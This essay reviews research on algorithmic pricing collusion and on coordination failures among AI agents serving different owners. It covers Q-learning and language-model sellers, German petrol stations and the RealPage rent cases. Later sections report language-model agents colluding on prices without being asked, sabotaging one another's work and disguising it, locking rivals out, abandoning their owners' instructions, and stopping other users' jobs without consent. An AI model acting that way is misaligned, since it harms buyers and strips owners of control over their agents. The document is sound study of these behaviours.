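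B's lottery can't threaten A, since it never responds to A's prices, and A's program only searches for its own best price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that each seller will earn at least a certain share of the monopoly profit whenever A uses a no-regret algorithm and B does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The guaranteed share is small, but their numerical results suggest that prices can reach at least the 74% in this example. They also show that if A's algorithm meets a stricter standard, *no swap regret*, there is an equilibrium with high prices in which neither seller would gain by switching algorithms.

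Arguably, a threat is still present in another form. If B began to undercut A every time, A's program would learn to charge less, which gives B a reason not to. But any competitive seller should adapt to its market in this way, so a rule against programs that make threats would have trouble excluding A's program.

Another possible rule would require pricing programs to meet the stricter standard, no swap regret. A program meets it if, for each price it charged, it could not have earned more by charging some other price on those occasions. When both sellers meet this standard, prices become competitive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a regulator could check it from data without reading the code. In the example, A would pass and B would fail, because B could have earned more by replacing its low prices with one just below A's. Checking only one seller might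 therefore miss the problem.

Programs that don't learn can also keep prices high. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, document that some online retailers use software that changes prices more often than other retailers do and responds automatically to rivals' prices. In their model, such simple rules can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

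Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle at mid-range values of the learning rate and exploration, or 97 years at one price change an hour. The programs began to earn extra profit well before they settled, and the researchers suggest that firms could train them in simulations before using them. For that to work, the training has to carry over to a new rival. When the researchers put programs from different pairs together, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in tens of thousands of periods, less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this re-matching with learning switched off. Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, so almost nothing the programs had learned carried over.

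Better algorithms reduce the delay. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes programs more advanced than Q-learning that learned to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs. In newer work that Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, trading programs that plan ahead learned to create price bubbles together and then sell out together. (Language models, which can set prices without any such training, raise the problem in a different form.)

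A smarter program may also take advantage of a simpler one instead of colluding with it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning program. Dou and colleagues reply that a trader has little reason to upgrade, since its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profit would shrink. But each trader still gains from a better program until the others catch up, so something must keep traders from upgrading, just as something must keep colluding sellers from cutting prices.

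The results also depend on technical choices. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave their programs 100 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, prices fell from 64% to 24% of the way towards the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues found a much smaller effect from the same change, but they measured profit and let training continue until strategies settled. The survey also reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations show several ways software can keep prices high, but field data are needed to establish whether it does so in practice.

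### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. Around 2017, pricing software that its makers described as AI became widely available to the stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

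Nobody published a list of the stations that had bought the software, so the researchers inferred which ones had from changes in their behaviour, as two of them explain in a summary of the study (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for abrupt changes in how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

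Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since well-run stations might be both more likely to buy the software and more profitable for other reasons. The researchers therefore relied on brand-level decisions. If a large share of a brand's stations adopted, its headquarters had probably encouraged them to, for reasons unrelated to any one station. Using this approach, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

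The effect on margins depended on competition. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40%, but only if all the stations adopted the software. An earlier draft of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found no change in margins in two-station markets when only one station adopted it. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station should have benefited whether or not its competitor adopted it too.

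After all the stations in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. As in the subscription example, a seller gains little from a price cut that its rival matches at once. In the draft, Assad and colleagues also found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which they interpret as time the software spent learning. At one price change an hour, a year contains fewer than 9,000 periods, about a hundredth of what Calvano and colleagues' programs needed. If the stations' software learned to collude, it must have used a faster learning method or started with more knowledge.

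The evidence that competition weakened is fairly strong, but the reason is less clear. The researchers could not see which software a station used, or whether neighbours had bought it from the same supplier, and they say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company. Their figures depend on how they identify adopters. In the draft, they used three signs of adoption, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average rise in margins of 9%. However, their draft estimate for two-station markets where both adopted was 38%, close to the later result for markets of two or three stations.

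### RealPage and shared rent software

In the simulations, each seller had its own program. Clark and Ershov warn that competitors could also give their data to the same supplier, whose software would coordinate their prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub.

Shared software could raise prices even if nobody designed it to. Suppose both subscription sellers let the same program set their prices. If A alone raises its price by $1, it loses 2,000 customers, half of them to B, but if both raise their prices by $1, each loses only 1,000. A program that moves its clients' prices together will therefore find customers less sensitive to price than a seller would find by changing its price alone. The most profitable price will appear to be $6, the monopoly price, instead of $4. Pooled data can also expose defection. If a landlord offers an unadvertised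 discount, a program with access to signed leases can detect it and adjust the rents it recommends to others.

US authorities made similar allegations against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government sued in August 2024, alleging that RealPage had collected nonpublic information from competing landlords and used it in its software to align rents, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). Prosecutors said this let landlords compete less and charge more, ProPublica reported. The government filed an amended complaint in January 2025, and the case came to include several large landlords as defendants. Pooling data could matter even if the landlords had never discussed rents with one another, although the law treats an agreement between competitors very differently from prices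 that merely move in parallel.

RealPage and the U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive information when its software recommends rents, and must stop surveying landlords for such information. It must also stop training the software on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). In addition, it must accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against the landlords. RealPage paid no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

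These terms restrict the pooling of data, not high prices, so they would do little about separate programs that each learned from public prices, like those in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

The settlement also left the allegations unproven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the parties agreed to it without a trial and that it is not evidence of wrongdoing, so no court had to decide whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Any estimate has the same problem as the petrol study. Landlords that use the software may differ from those that don't, and the software may raise their income by predicting demand better as well as by weakening competition.

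Some of the landlords have paid to settle. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. In a separate case in Tennessee, renters alleged a conspiracy to inflate rents across the country. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to a fund of $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The settlement covers tenants who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 at properties licensed to use the software. The court has approved it, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

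## Language models as competing sellers

The Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to keep prices high. A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set prices immediately from instructions in plain English. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

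### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish and colleagues used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, in which the competitive price was about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Two agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then wrote out its reasoning, new notes and a price. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions did not mention collusion, explain how demand worked or state that the rival was also a computer program.

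The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. One version, called the profit prompt here, added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, added that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales.

In 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The sales prompt produced an average price of $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prices under the profit prompt were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to the monopoly profit. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes every time, so the difference in prices did not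 come from what the agents knew.

A shopkeeper might choose the profit prompt without intending to collude, and asking the model about it might not help. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. In another test, they gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the sales prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

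The result also held when the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4. The average price was $1.79, and the sellers gained a little over 40% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. Agents also colluded as buyers in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally. With a prompt stressing that low bids mean higher profits, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. A prompt stressing that high bids win more auctions reduced this to 0.6%.

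### How much price-war warnings matter

Prices may have stayed high because the agents wanted to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in the agents' plans, and 221 of them were about avoiding one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote more of these sentences. But a language model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices, so the researchers tested whether these sentences affected prices.

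The researchers returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced one agent's plan with a warning against price wars, deleted its other notes and had the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 such tests, the warning raised the price by about 4 cents on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Deleting the notes cannot explain both results, so the agents' written plans did affect their prices.

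Four cents is only about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. The agents also rarely mentioned price wars: the 239 sentences came from a total of more than 88,000. The researchers call concern about price wars a contributing factor, and the evidence supports that modest description. (The effect could build up over time, since each price influences the rival's next one.)

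They also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. With the profit prompt, a seller responded to a rival's 10-cent price cut by lowering its own price by about 1 cent on average in the next period. With the sales prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. The researchers consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. But in this market, a seller maximizing only its current profit would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its price by about 4 cents, because its most profitable price would have fallen. A 1-cent response is therefore poor evidence of punishment.

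The same problem can affect tests that force one seller to cut its price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) calculated how a seller with no interest in punishment would have reacted to such a cut. When the rival could see the cut, this reaction accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment by Q-learning agents.

### Agents that can talk

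In Fish and colleagues' experiment, prices were the only means of communication. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with and without a private channel. Three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost of 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With the channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

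Without the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because sellers of the same product would also charge the same amount if competition had driven prices down to cost. The explicit agreements are more troubling because no owner had asked for them and the agents reached them in about the time it takes to exchange a few messages.

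### Choosing quantities instead of prices

Other researchers have used Cournot games, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Firms cooperate in these games by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents chose both output and investment. They kept the price above the competitive level, and each earned at least the competitive profit, though some earned more than others.

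The paper argues that this was deliberate, since the agents were good at optimising. They chose the most profitable level of investment 99.8% of the time. But full investment was the best choice whatever a firm produced, so an agent could find it without thinking about its rivals. Choosing the right investment therefore does not show that the agents could have found the competitive output.

*Institutional AI* (2026) follows an earlier experiment in which language models divided up a market by specialising in different products, without exchanging messages. According to Lee's summary of the new results in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude made no reliable difference, but an external enforcement system reduced collusion.

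Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, find that fairness is central to the agents' written reasoning. They tested Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game and in a bidding game. In the bidding game, each agent pays its bid and gets a share of a resource in proportion to that bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and earns 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. An agent that defected by bidding about 0.35 while the other bid 0.1 would earn 1.2.

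In one run, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second bid 0.2. The first now had only a third of the resource but earned 0.57, more than in the equilibrium. It kept its bid at 0.1, explaining that this invited the other to lower its bid too and "equalize our profits".

Yao and colleagues model such an agent as maximising its own payoff, plus a weight times the other agents' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting differently from them. The weight on others' payoffs drops almost to zero after a rival defects. It also shrinks as the last round approaches, and it is small when agents can see only the total of everyone's choices. These patterns resemble the predictions of repeated-game theory, in which a known end date and poor monitoring make cooperation harder.

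Much of the cooperation came from the instructions, though. In the bidding game, the researchers told agents that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and instructed them to signal their willingness to cooperate, match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told only to seek the highest total payoff over many rounds changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. The researchers also derived their model partly from the agents' written reasoning, but did not run a test like the one in which Fish and colleagues replaced their agents' plans.

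### Patience, data and the size of the model

Sellers in a real market are unlikely to use identical models with identical instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well collusion survives such differences. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, in the same simulated market. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

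| Sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one large model and one small | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The five sellers never settled, so their figure is the lowest price any of them charged in the last period, averaged over the runs.

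The first two rows fit the theory well because the impatient sellers competed and the patient ones colluded. The third row, for mixed pairs, fits less well. No threat can deter a completely impatient seller, so a grim trigger would fail and both sellers should charge $1.47. Their prices were 10% higher than that.

One run suggests an explanation. The patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. A seller whose rival charges $1.65 maximises its current profit by charging about $1.55, so even an entirely selfish seller would have charged more than $1.47. The patient agent was mostly keeping prices high by itself. Both agents earned more than the competitive profit, but the impatient one earned more than the patient one.

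Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience undermine collusion, but their results show only that replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowers prices. The 10% for one patient and one impatient seller is close to the midpoint between the 0% for two impatient sellers and the 22% for two patient ones, so these figures don't show that the difference between the sellers has an effect of its own.

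The result for unequal data has stronger theoretical support. A seller risks less by cutting its price if its rival often fails to notice cuts. For the two sellers of AI subscriptions, the threshold discount factor for keeping the monopoly price would rise from 0.53 to 0.69 if a rival noticed only half of all cuts. In the run the researchers describe, the agent without access to its rival's prices charged a steady $1.60. The other agent first tried a higher price, got no response and then undercut its rival at $1.55. But the experiment has no pair in which *both* sellers lack the data, so it cannot separate the effect of unequal information from that of less information.

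A difference in model size hardly affected the price. The large model had about 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the small one had about 14 billion. The pair took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two large models. In the run described, the large model kept its price fairly steady, and the small one experimented before following it. After that, the large model charged about 5 cents less than the small one and so won more of the customers.

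Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program did more to prevent collusion. The pair did not settle in any run. The lowest final price was 2% above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8% above it when the program was still learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that this could explain why margins at German petrol stations rose only when all the stations in a market adopted pricing software. The comparison is loose because stations without the software were not necessarily using another algorithm.

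### The puzzle of three sellers

Theory predicts that collusion becomes harder with each additional seller, so it is odd that three sellers charged more than two did. Part of the oddity arises because the researchers measured every price increase from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The monopoly price rises, because customers who leave one colluding seller have more colluding sellers to go to. Lee gives both prices for four sellers, and they can be calculated for three and five with the same demand formula.

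| Patient sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the distance to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

With these baselines, five sellers no longer look competitive. Even the cheapest of them charged about 15% more than the competitive price, compared with 3% in the original figures. Collusion still weakens from three sellers to five, but by less than those figures showed.

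The result with three sellers is even more puzzling because they reached exactly the monopoly price, $2.00. This may be luck, since $2.00 is a round number, which agents that cannot communicate may find easy to settle on. One agent justified charging $2.00 by saying that it matched its competitors' prices. If the monopoly price were $2.17, the same agents might well settle on $2.00 again.

Groups of four and five sellers seem to have done worse because they had trouble settling on a price. Four sellers took 542 periods to bring their prices within 5% of one another, and five never did. Impatience cannot explain the result, because a grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price among five sellers in this market with a discount factor of about 0.62, and the prompt gave them 0.95.

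### The same tests on a newer model

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average. Making one of them impatient lowered the price to $2.00, and taking away one seller's data lowered it to $2.09. The researchers see the same pattern as before, with differences between sellers lowering prices.

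But all three prices are above the monopoly price of $1.92. At $2.31 the sellers lose so many customers that each earns barely more than it would under competition. At $2.00 they would earn almost the full monopoly profit. So with GPT-5-mini, replacing a patient seller with an impatient one may well have made the pair better at exploiting buyers. Two impatient sellers charged $1.05, far below the competitive price, so the model was not simply playing the one-period equilibrium either.

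An instruction to avoid collusion pushed the price for two patient sellers down to $1.04. At that price, sellers would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few owners would choose such an instruction. The prohibition in *Institutional AI*, however, had no reliable effect, which suggests that success depends on the model, the market or the wording of the ban.

### Who leads and who profits

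In Lee's experiment, four sellers competed for 200 periods. Lee used inexpensive models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Either all four sellers used the same model, two used one model and two used another, or each used a different model. The profit gain is again 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit.

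| Sellers' models | Average profit gain | Runs with settled prices (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| All GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

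The number of sellers is a poor guide to collusion among language models unless the model is also known. Keppo and colleagues' four sellers raised prices 42% of the way to the monopoly level, while four Claude sellers raised them 80% of the way.

Profit gain can also be low because prices are too high. The GPT sellers charged $2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price, and lost customers. They planned only to stay close to rivals' prices and did not calculate profit, so prices drifted toward those of whichever seller had changed its price last. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices got stuck at $3.00, which every Gemini seller charged in the first period. At that price, each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

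Gemini tended to lead on price, starting at $3.00, while Claude always started at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped responding to undercutting. Prices stayed near the level they had reached by then, which was usually higher when Gemini was in the market.

In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini led prices up but profited less than DeepSeek. Gemini charged about 6 cents more on average, and its profit gain was 59%, compared with 87% for DeepSeek. The price difference persisted because, once prices had settled, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. An investigator who looked for the seller that had led prices up would therefore often find one that had gained relatively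 little from the increase.

Mixing models in a market had no clear effect on average. The profit gain was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that Gemini raises prices in mixed markets is also tentative. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, none had a statistically significant effect on Lee's main test, though the fall in the market with one of each model remained significant on a second test. The evidence for differences between single-model markets is much stronger.

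### Meeting the same rival again

The operator of an online platform may decide which sellers face each other. Arslan and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance, then tested whether this matters. Four agents traded in pairs. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others switched partners at random. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the prices.

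Keeping the same partner raised profits, averaged over training, by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The plausible range was 20% to 35%, and the effect appeared in all 20 pairs of runs. A natural explanation, from the theory of repeated games, is that a seller can punish a rival only if they meet again.

That explanation fails for half of the experiment, where the agents could not see their rivals' prices and so could not respond to a cut. Keeping the same partner raised prices just as much in those runs, and they were the only ones where the effect on profits was clear by the end of training. When agents could see each other's prices, much of the effect came from prices rising sooner rather than ending up higher.

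The researchers' preferred explanation resembles the case of the two memoryless programs that happened to try $6 in the same months. When two learners compete repeatedly, a high price set by one also rewards whatever the other was doing at the time, so their estimates can rise together. About half of the predictions the researchers made to test this idea were in the right direction, so it remains plausible but unproven.

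In an exploratory extension, language models set the prices themselves. When the prompt left out the rival's price, two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 charged more if they kept the same rival, and the smaller model's result appeared again in new runs. When the prompt included the rival's price, the results were inconsistent. Models from two other families charged high prices whether or not their rivals changed. Changing sellers' rivals may therefore do little to lower the prices some language models set, and a platform could not do it where customers compare every seller at once.

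### From simulations to real markets

Nearly all of these results come from the same demand formula. Costs never change, each seller has one product, and no new seller can enter and undercut the rest. A real manager would probably step in if a price of $3.00 drove away most of the firm's customers, so the strangest outcomes are unlikely to last. But a manager would have no reason to step in if the software reached a high price that was profitable.

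It is also unclear what patience means for a language model. A firm's discount factor depends on interest rates and the market's prospects, but an agent's is only a sentence in its prompt. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a discount factor of 0 removed collusion. But when Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the sales prompt stating that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price stayed at $1.69. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the sentence drew attention to the future. So a firm's financial position may have little influence on how patiently its pricing agent behaves.

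Small choices in how an experiment is set up can affect prices more than the factors that theory emphasises. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices ranged from near the monopoly level to the competitive level, depending on how the researchers deployed the agents. Some of the most competitive results came from agents that saw rivals' prices along with summaries of past prices, but in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were higher when both sellers could see each other's. The studies also used different models, many of which were small, cheap or already old by late 2026, so the rankings in Lee's tables will probably soon be out of date.

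Finally, the researchers chose each seller's model and prompt, whereas real owners can switch. In Lee's results, sellers in an all-Gemini market had an average profit gain of 72%. If two of them switched to DeepSeek, those two could expect 87% and the others 59%. If the others switched too, all four could expect only 24%, the average in an all-DeepSeek market. For two pairs of owners, the choice of model therefore resembles the game of Chicken. Each pair would prefer that the other use Gemini, which keeps prices up, but would rather use it themselves than have nobody use it. Buyers would gain from the first switch, because the average price was $2.29 with four Gemini sellers and $1.82 with two of each.

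## Agents that serve different owners

Agents that keep prices high serve the sellers that own them, but in other settings agents can do just what their owners want and still leave every owner worse off. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates problems of control, where an agent fails its own owner, from problems of cooperation, where agents fail to work well together. It proves that even if each agent has exactly its owner's goals and always plays its best response to the others, the only Nash equilibrium can fall short of the best possible result by any amount.

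### A shared service

Suppose four people's agents share a data service that slows down as it gets busier. Each agent can run two or three jobs an hour. A job is worth $16 to the agent's owner, minus $1 for every job running on the service, because each job delays the results.

| Agents running three jobs | Owner of an agent running two gets | Owner of an agent running three gets | All owners together |
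|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 | – | $64 |
| 1 | $14 | $21 | $63 |
| 2 | $12 | $18 | $60 |
| 3 | $10 | $15 | $55 |
| 4 | – | $12 | $48 |

An agent earns its owner more by running three jobs instead of two, whatever the others do. It earns $21 instead of $16 if the others each run two, and $12 instead of $10 if they each run three. So four agents that faithfully serve their own owners all run three, and each owner gets $12 instead of the $16 they would get if every agent ran two. Incentives alone cause this failure. A single agent working for all four owners would run two jobs for each. If the agents shared the service every hour and could see each other's jobs, a grim trigger, in which each agent runs two jobs until another runs three and then runs three from then on, would keep them all at two if their discount factor were at least about 0.56. But agents that share a service often can't tell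 who is using it.

Overuse can also destroy a resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which agents draw on a stock that regrows from whatever they leave. With four agents and 20 rounds, each collects 40 in total if all show restraint in every round. If one agent always takes a double share, it collects 46 and the others get 23 each. If all four take double shares, each gets 4 in the first round and nothing grows back.

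Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each picked a language model, told it to be either selfish or public-spirited, and sometimes copied users whose agents had earned more. When the agents played in larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and total earnings were low. The selfish instructions partly caused this, but the incentives led users to choose those instructions. The researchers also cite a real case in which AI companies' programs, competing to download training data, knocked some small code-hosting websites offline.

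An agent may overuse a resource without anyone telling it to be selfish. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), each agent had the goal of keeping its own electricity running and no instruction to protect a shared reserve. The agents drew the reserve down too far, although calculations showed that they could have sustained it. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents at first helped clean a river they all depended on. Over successive trials they cleaned less, and some agents' notes show that they had decided to rely on others.

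### One agent each or one for everyone

Everyday tasks can go wrong even when nobody gains much by defecting. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) wrote 77 scenarios in which several people's requests compete for something limited. They compared one agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one person. The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other.

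| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |
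| Group order or booking | One person's special request honoured | 88% / 44% | 75% / 37% |

Communication helped with the computing budget, where teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But many agents never did anything. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The researchers then added an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others, which improved results at every team size. When they told this agent to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. The main problem seems to have been that no agent took charge of setting priorities.

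Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with this interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it.

Lack of communication was a poor explanation for the teams' failures at the clinic. Agents could read shared patient notes, and for four of the five models tested, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book an urgent patient. In 57% of those failures, the agent handling the case had all the facts about the urgency. More specific instructions, such as a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%. The single agent succeeded 84% of the time, but it did not get the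 extra instructions.

Group orders often failed because messages arrived too late. For example, one person might ask for only a side dish so that the others could spend more. The agent placing the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had read it before paying in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. House rules against altering other people's items also helped, but Opus 5 agents still made such changes in about 62% of runs.

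The single agent in Paliskara and colleagues' comparison both sees every request and is responsible for everyone, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from conflicting interests. The fixes that worked suggest that vague instructions and poor communication caused much of the gap.

### Conflicting instructions

Agents cannot satisfy every owner by communicating if the owners want incompatible things. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, sometimes disguising what they had done, and some locked the others out of the system.

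Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, however, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

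Agents reached truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. So their instructions caused the conflict, and not knowing each other's instructions made it worse.

A truce between agents doesn't necessarily serve their owners. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their owners' instructions. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The owners had not agreed to any contest, so they could have lost control of their agents even where the outcome looks cooperative.

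### Agents that act alike

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which causes trouble when they need to take turns. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it automated requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The lack of communication contributed, and so did incentives, since an agent that asked less often would probably have lost its place to those that kept asking.

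Talking does not always help similar agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total payoff.

A small difference between agents can be enough to make them spread out across shared resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs on shared resources. Giving each agent a different private number raised the average from 6.0 jobs to 7.25 with a model called Sol, and from 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. When all nine agents got the same number, the average was 5.1 with Sol and 5.5 with Gemini. The numbers did not change the payoffs or the task, but similar agents could use them to make different choices. This did not work with Haiku agents, which all chose the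 same option regardless of their numbers.

### Competing for customers

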